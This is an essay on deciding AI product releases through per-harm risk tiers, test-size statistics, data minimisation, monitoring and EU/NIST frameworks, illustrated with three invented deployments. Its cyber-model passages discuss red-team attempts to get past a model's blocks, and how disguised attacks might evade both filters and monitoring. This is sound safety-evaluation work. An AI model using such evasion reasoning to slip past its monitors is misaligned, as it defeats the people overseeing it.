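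OpenAI could not have predicted in December 2022 that a newspaper would want its users' conversations, but it could have known that companies get sued, suppliers get hacked and whoever obtains data will use it for their own purposes. Before collecting a new kind of data, a company can ask what a court, a thief or a future employee might do with it. If the answer is worrying and the data has only a minor use, the company should not collect it.

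## Making both decisions for one release

OpenAI's GPT-4o update needed a better test but no extra personal data, and the names OpenAI sent to Mixpanel had nothing to do with testing. A company that only asks how careful to be in general could make both mistakes. It needs to decide separately how much to test and which data to collect, but it can make both decisions in one procedure by considering each harm in turn.

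### The procedure

1. List the ways the release could hurt somebody, who would suffer and what would cause it.
2. Give each harm its own risk tier.
3. Set a tolerable harm rate and a loss ratio for each harm before anybody sees a test result.
4. Choose tests that could reveal the harm, and calculate how many to run.
5. For each item of personal data that a test or safeguard seems to need, name the decision it could change and look for a less intrusive source.
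6. Release fully, release with limits, or wait.

The decision about tests comes before the decision about data because a company can't know which data it needs until it has a test plan. It may then have to revise the plan. If a test depends on data the company can't justify collecting, the company can choose another test or release the product to fewer people.

Each harm has to pass separately, because an overall score could let a hiring tool's good security hide its discrimination against women.

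Some harms call for a design change more than extensive testing. For example, a meeting tool could send a confidential summary to the wrong employee. If the software can send summaries only to people invited to the meeting, the company mainly has to check that this restriction works.

### Replacing tests with monitoring or access limits

Testing, monitoring and access limits can partly replace one another. For harms that come from deliberate attacks, a simple estimate shows how:

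harms per year = attempts per year × harm rate × (1 − share stopped in time)

Tests provide evidence about the harm rate, access limits reduce the number of attempts, and monitoring can stop some successful attempts before they do damage.

Suppose a developer expects 20,000 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a cyberattack, and would tolerate two successes. Without monitoring, the tolerable harm rate is 0.01%. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the developer needs 92,097 clean tests. If monitoring stops 90% of the successful attempts in time, the tolerable rate rises to 0.1% and the developer needs 9,204. Vetting that cuts the attempts to 2,000 would have the same effect. With both monitoring and vetting, the developer needs 915 tests.

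The developer also has to show that its monitoring stops at least 90% of successful attempts. It could do this by simulating 29 attacks and checking that the monitoring stops all of them, because monitoring that stops fewer than 90% would stop all 29 less than 5% of the time. These 29 attacks would replace almost 83,000 tests, although each would take far longer than a single prompt. The simulated attacks should be ones that have already got past the model's other safeguards, because a disguise that gets an attack past a filter may also hide it from the monitoring. Monitoring that catches 90% of ordinary attacks could therefore catch far fewer of these.

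Monitoring can also reveal harms that are too rare for any feasible test to find. If a chatbot fails dangerously once in a million conversations, a company needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 100,000 conversations a day after release, it would reach three million in a month. But by then about three people would have experienced a dangerous failure, and the company might have had to analyse all three million conversations to find those failures.

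Releasing the chatbot to 1% of users first wouldn't help much with such a rare failure, since those users would take more than eight years to have three million conversations. It helps with failures that are more common. If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong and the company takes five days to notice and withdraw the product, a full release harms about 500 people, while a 1% release harms about five.

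Relying on monitoring makes the most sense when the company can repair the harm. An employee can correct a bad meeting summary, but by the time monitoring reveals a successful attack on a hospital, patients may already have missed treatment.

Monitoring doesn't always require access to private conversations. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, suggests lighter monitoring for specialised models that anybody can download. Developers can read public feedback on forums and code-sharing sites, and a complaint button lets users choose what to send. Neither method works well for harms that people don't notice, such as an unfair rejection by recruitment software.

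Restricting access can replace some testing and monitoring, and it needn't involve personal data. A developer can switch off a dangerous function or limit requests per account. The main drawback is that honest users lose a useful tool or have to wait for it.

These limits work only while the developer controls the model. Partnership on AI points out that a developer who has published a model's weights effectively can't shut down the systems others build with them.

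### Three invented deployments

The table applies the procedure to three invented products. The test numbers for the summariser and the cyber model depend on five assumptions: no test produces a harmful result, the tests are independent, the judge misses nothing, the prior odds are even, and the acceptable harm rate is half the unacceptable rate.

| | Meeting summariser | EU hiring screener | Cyber model |
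|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | A summary records a decision nobody made | Qualified people from one group face more rejections | A user gets help breaking into a protected system |
| Risk tier | Low | High-risk under the AI Act | Developer's highest cyber tier |
| Loss ratio | 2 | Not used; 5% significance and 80% power instead | 100 |
| What the tests must detect | Harm rate of 1% | Error rates of 10% and 15% in two groups | Harm rate of 0.01% |
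| Size of test | 138 meetings | 683 qualified people per group | 92,097 attacks |
| Data to use | List of attendees | Ethnicity of a sample | Registration details of vetted organisations |
| Data to refuse | Voiceprints and mood scores | Photos, social media profiles and every applicant's ethnicity | ID from ordinary users |
| Decision | Release | Wait | Release with limits |

The meeting summariser is for a company's own staff, who will usually notice if a summary includes a decision nobody made. Employees can test it by acting out made-up meetings. A tool with a 1% harm rate would pass all 138 tests about 25% of the time. That risk would be reckless for a medical device, but it is reasonable when a mistake is only twice as bad as a delay. If one test summary is wrong, the odds that the tool is unsafe double, and the company needs another 138 clean tests to bring them back down.

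Suppose the supplier also offers to recognise speakers by their voices and score how engaged they seem. The company should refuse both. The calendar already lists who attended, and an engagement score wouldn't make the summary more accurate. The company can delete each recording once someone approves the summary. After release it can count how often people correct the summaries, which doesn't require keeping what anyone said.

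The hiring screener belongs to a private employer in the EU. An error here means the screener rejects a qualified applicant, so the 683 people in each group must all be qualified. Recruiters have to decide who is qualified without seeing the screener's scores. If they share its biases, as they may, the test would miss some discrimination. The employer should therefore remove names from the applications and have two recruiters assess each one.

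So far, only 300 qualified applicants from the minority group have told the employer their ethnicity. Detecting a five-point gap requires at least about 400, so the employer should wait. In the meantime, it can run the screener in the background while recruiters make every decision. If 60 more qualified applicants from the minority disclose their ethnicity each month, the employer will have 500 within four months. It can then compare them with about 1,420 people from the majority.

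At the 80% power used in this calculation, the test also has a one-in-five chance of missing a real five-point gap. Reducing that to one in ten would take about 914 people per group, so the employer has to decide whether a better chance of finding discrimination justifies asking more people about their ethnicity. It has no such reason to collect applicants' photos or search their social media, which could reveal their religion or ethnicity to software that is not supposed to use either.

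After release, a recruiter should still make the final decision. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over unlawful automated decisions, according to the EDPB news feed republished by Europrivacy.

Anybody can use the cyber model, but the general version blocks requests for help with serious attacks. The 92,097 tests are attempts to get past those blocks. The model passes only if no test produces a harmful result, which is a very strict standard. A model with a harm rate of 0.005% (one in 20,000), the acceptable level in the calculation, would pass only about 1% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a harm rate of about one in 133,000. The developer could allow a few harmful results, but each would require about 13,900 more tests without one. In practice,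 it would probably fix the flaw and have to repeat many of the tests.

A version without the blocks can't pass, because security teams need the same abilities that attackers want. The developer can offer that version only to vetted organisations, and it has good reason to check their registration details and security contacts. It doesn't need a passport from a student who uses the general version for homework. It could also leave business customers' conversation logs with those customers.

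### Changing one assumption

Suppose the company with the meeting summariser starts using the summaries in staff appraisals. The software is the same, but an invented remark could now keep somebody from being promoted. Because the AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, the tool would probably become high-risk. If the loss ratio rises from 2 to 100, the company needs 915 clean tests and has only 138. It should stop using the summaries for appraisals until it has done the rest.

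The new use also affects which data the company can justify collecting. It previously had no reason to ask about employees' first languages. But if the tool misunderstands people with certain accents, their appraisals could suffer, so the company might now ask a small group of volunteers for their first languages. Collecting voiceprints and mood scores would still be unjustified.

A smaller change may not affect the decision. If two managers disagree about whether the summariser's original loss ratio should be 2 or 4, the company can run 276 tests and satisfy both.

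If the developer planned to publish the cyber model's weights, the decision would change from a limited release to waiting. Attackers could remove the blocks, and the developer could no longer close their accounts or monitor what they do. The results of the 92,097 tests would still apply to the hosted version, but attackers would have little reason to use it.

### Comparison with official frameworks

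Article 27 of the EU AI Act already requires something similar. Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using certain high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, who it will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for certain other purposes, such as credit scoring.

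An ordinary private employer therefore doesn't need a FRIA for its hiring screener, while a city council using the same software does. This is odd, because applicants face the same risk of discrimination in both cases. A private employer would be sensible to do at least a short version voluntarily.

The duty begins on 2 December 2027, according to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026). Rijo also describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numeric scores or averages across rights. The method appears to come from Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), which carries a notice that it isn't official EU guidance.

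Refusing to average makes sense for the same reason that each harm should pass separately. Four levels also work better than a harm rate for harms that are hard to count, such as losing a fair chance to appeal. But an employer that rates the risk of discrimination as "high" still doesn't know whether to test 200 people or 700. It could use the levels to choose which harms to measure, and statistics to set the size of each test.

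Deployers must send the results of a FRIA to a public authority on a standard questionnaire. The European Commission invites comments on a draft of this questionnaire in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A FRIA therefore gives regulators more information than a DPIA usually does, since a company must consult the privacy authority about a DPIA only if a high risk remains.

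The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the procedure described here, listing the harms corresponds to "map", testing to "measure", and the release decision to "manage". "Govern" covers who is responsible for these steps.

NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two companies could both follow it carefully and release systems with very different harm rates. It lists privacy as one quality of a trustworthy system, but it is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige a company to justify collecting an extra field of personal data, as the GDPR would.

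The EDPB and the European Commission are also writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In November 2025, the head of the EDPS expected them early the next year, according to Andrews in *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*, but by January the EDPB and EDPS were promising them for later in 2026. In early November, even a draft didn't seem to be out, since Europrivacy's copy of the EDPB's latest news didn't list one.

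The guidelines should cover subjects including risk assessments and bias detection, and may let companies combine a FRIA and a DPIA in one document, Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels*. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told a conference that a company that needs a FRIA will most likely need a DPIA too, but that the reverse isn't necessarily true.

A single document would save companies from describing the same system twice. It could also lead them to treat a system's danger as a reason to collect more data. They can reduce this risk by writing separate conclusions about the system and about each item of data.

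### Who should decide

The people who want to launch a product shouldn't set its tolerable harm rate, because they gain from an early release. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission hasn't provided a specific method for calculating risk under the AI Act, and they consider the choice of method political. Ideally, a public authority should set the limit for harms that could reach thousands of outsiders. Until one does, the company's board or a safety committee independent of the product team should set it in writing before the tests begin.

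Someone other than the head of testing should approve the request for personal data, because the head of testing has good reason to want realistic conversations and may underestimate how much users would mind. The company's data protection officer is the obvious person to challenge the request, but shouldn't approve it. The GDPR doesn't allow the officer to take on duties that create a conflict of interest, and deciding why the company uses data and then checking that decision would create one. A senior manager can decide instead, and explain in writing any decision that goes against the officer's advice.

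The company should also ask some of the people affected. Job applicants may object to a question that seems harmless to an engineer, and employees may know that people stop speaking freely when a meeting is recorded. Those affected can't answer the statistical questions, but they may point out a harm missing from the list.

All this would be excessive for the meeting summariser. One manager could make both decisions in an afternoon, as long as they didn't build or buy the tool. A small developer of a dangerous model can't simplify the process this much, though it could pay an outside expert to review the harm rate and the tests.

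Regulators can help before a launch. The Irish Data Protection Commission often takes the lead in supervising large technology companies because many have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on its supervision of about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, mostly before a launch, and the commission wants at least eight weeks' notice, according to A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026).

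The commission doesn't approve products, and companies don't have to follow its recommendations, although it can use its other powers if they ignore a serious problem. A developer should contact it while planning the tests, because once they are finished, the developer has already used the data that the commission might have questioned. The review covers only data protection, so a favourable response doesn't show that 92,097 attacks were enough.

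### What record to keep

A company can keep one record of both decisions. For each harm, it should note the tier, the tolerable rate, the loss ratio, and who set them and when. It should list the tests, including any that produced harmful results. For each item of data, it can copy in the reasons and the deletion date it settled on before collecting anything.

A&O Shearman reports that the Irish commission may ask a company to pause a launch if the company claims compliance in its documents without giving evidence. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form that combines both assessments, has separate headings for data minimisation, storage limits and the opinions of the people whose data the company uses. A company could shorten the form considerably for a simple product.

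A company needs one justification for collecting personal data and another for how long it keeps it. In May 2026, the Italian data protection authority fined the airline Emirates €180,000 over a medical form for passengers who need assistance. The authority accepted that the airline could need health information to fly these passengers safely, but found seven years too long to keep it, according to Europrivacy's copy of the EDPB news. A release record that explained only why the data was useful would not have revealed this problem.

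The record should also include any disagreement and the assumption that, if wrong, would be most likely to change the decision. For the summariser, the company could write "Approved for meeting notes, not for appraisals." A manager who later wants to use the summaries in appraisals would then know that the company has to reconsider the release. The record needs to name the people who made the decision, but not the testers.

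Publishing part of the record would make weak decisions harder to hide. When the Commission proposed ending the requirement for companies to register systems they had exempted from the high-risk category, the EDPB and EDPS argued that public registration helps customers check a company's reasoning, and that the risk to the company's reputation discourages poor excuses. A developer could likewise publish the harm rates it considers tolerable, the number of tests and the kinds of personal data it used, while keeping any working attacks private.
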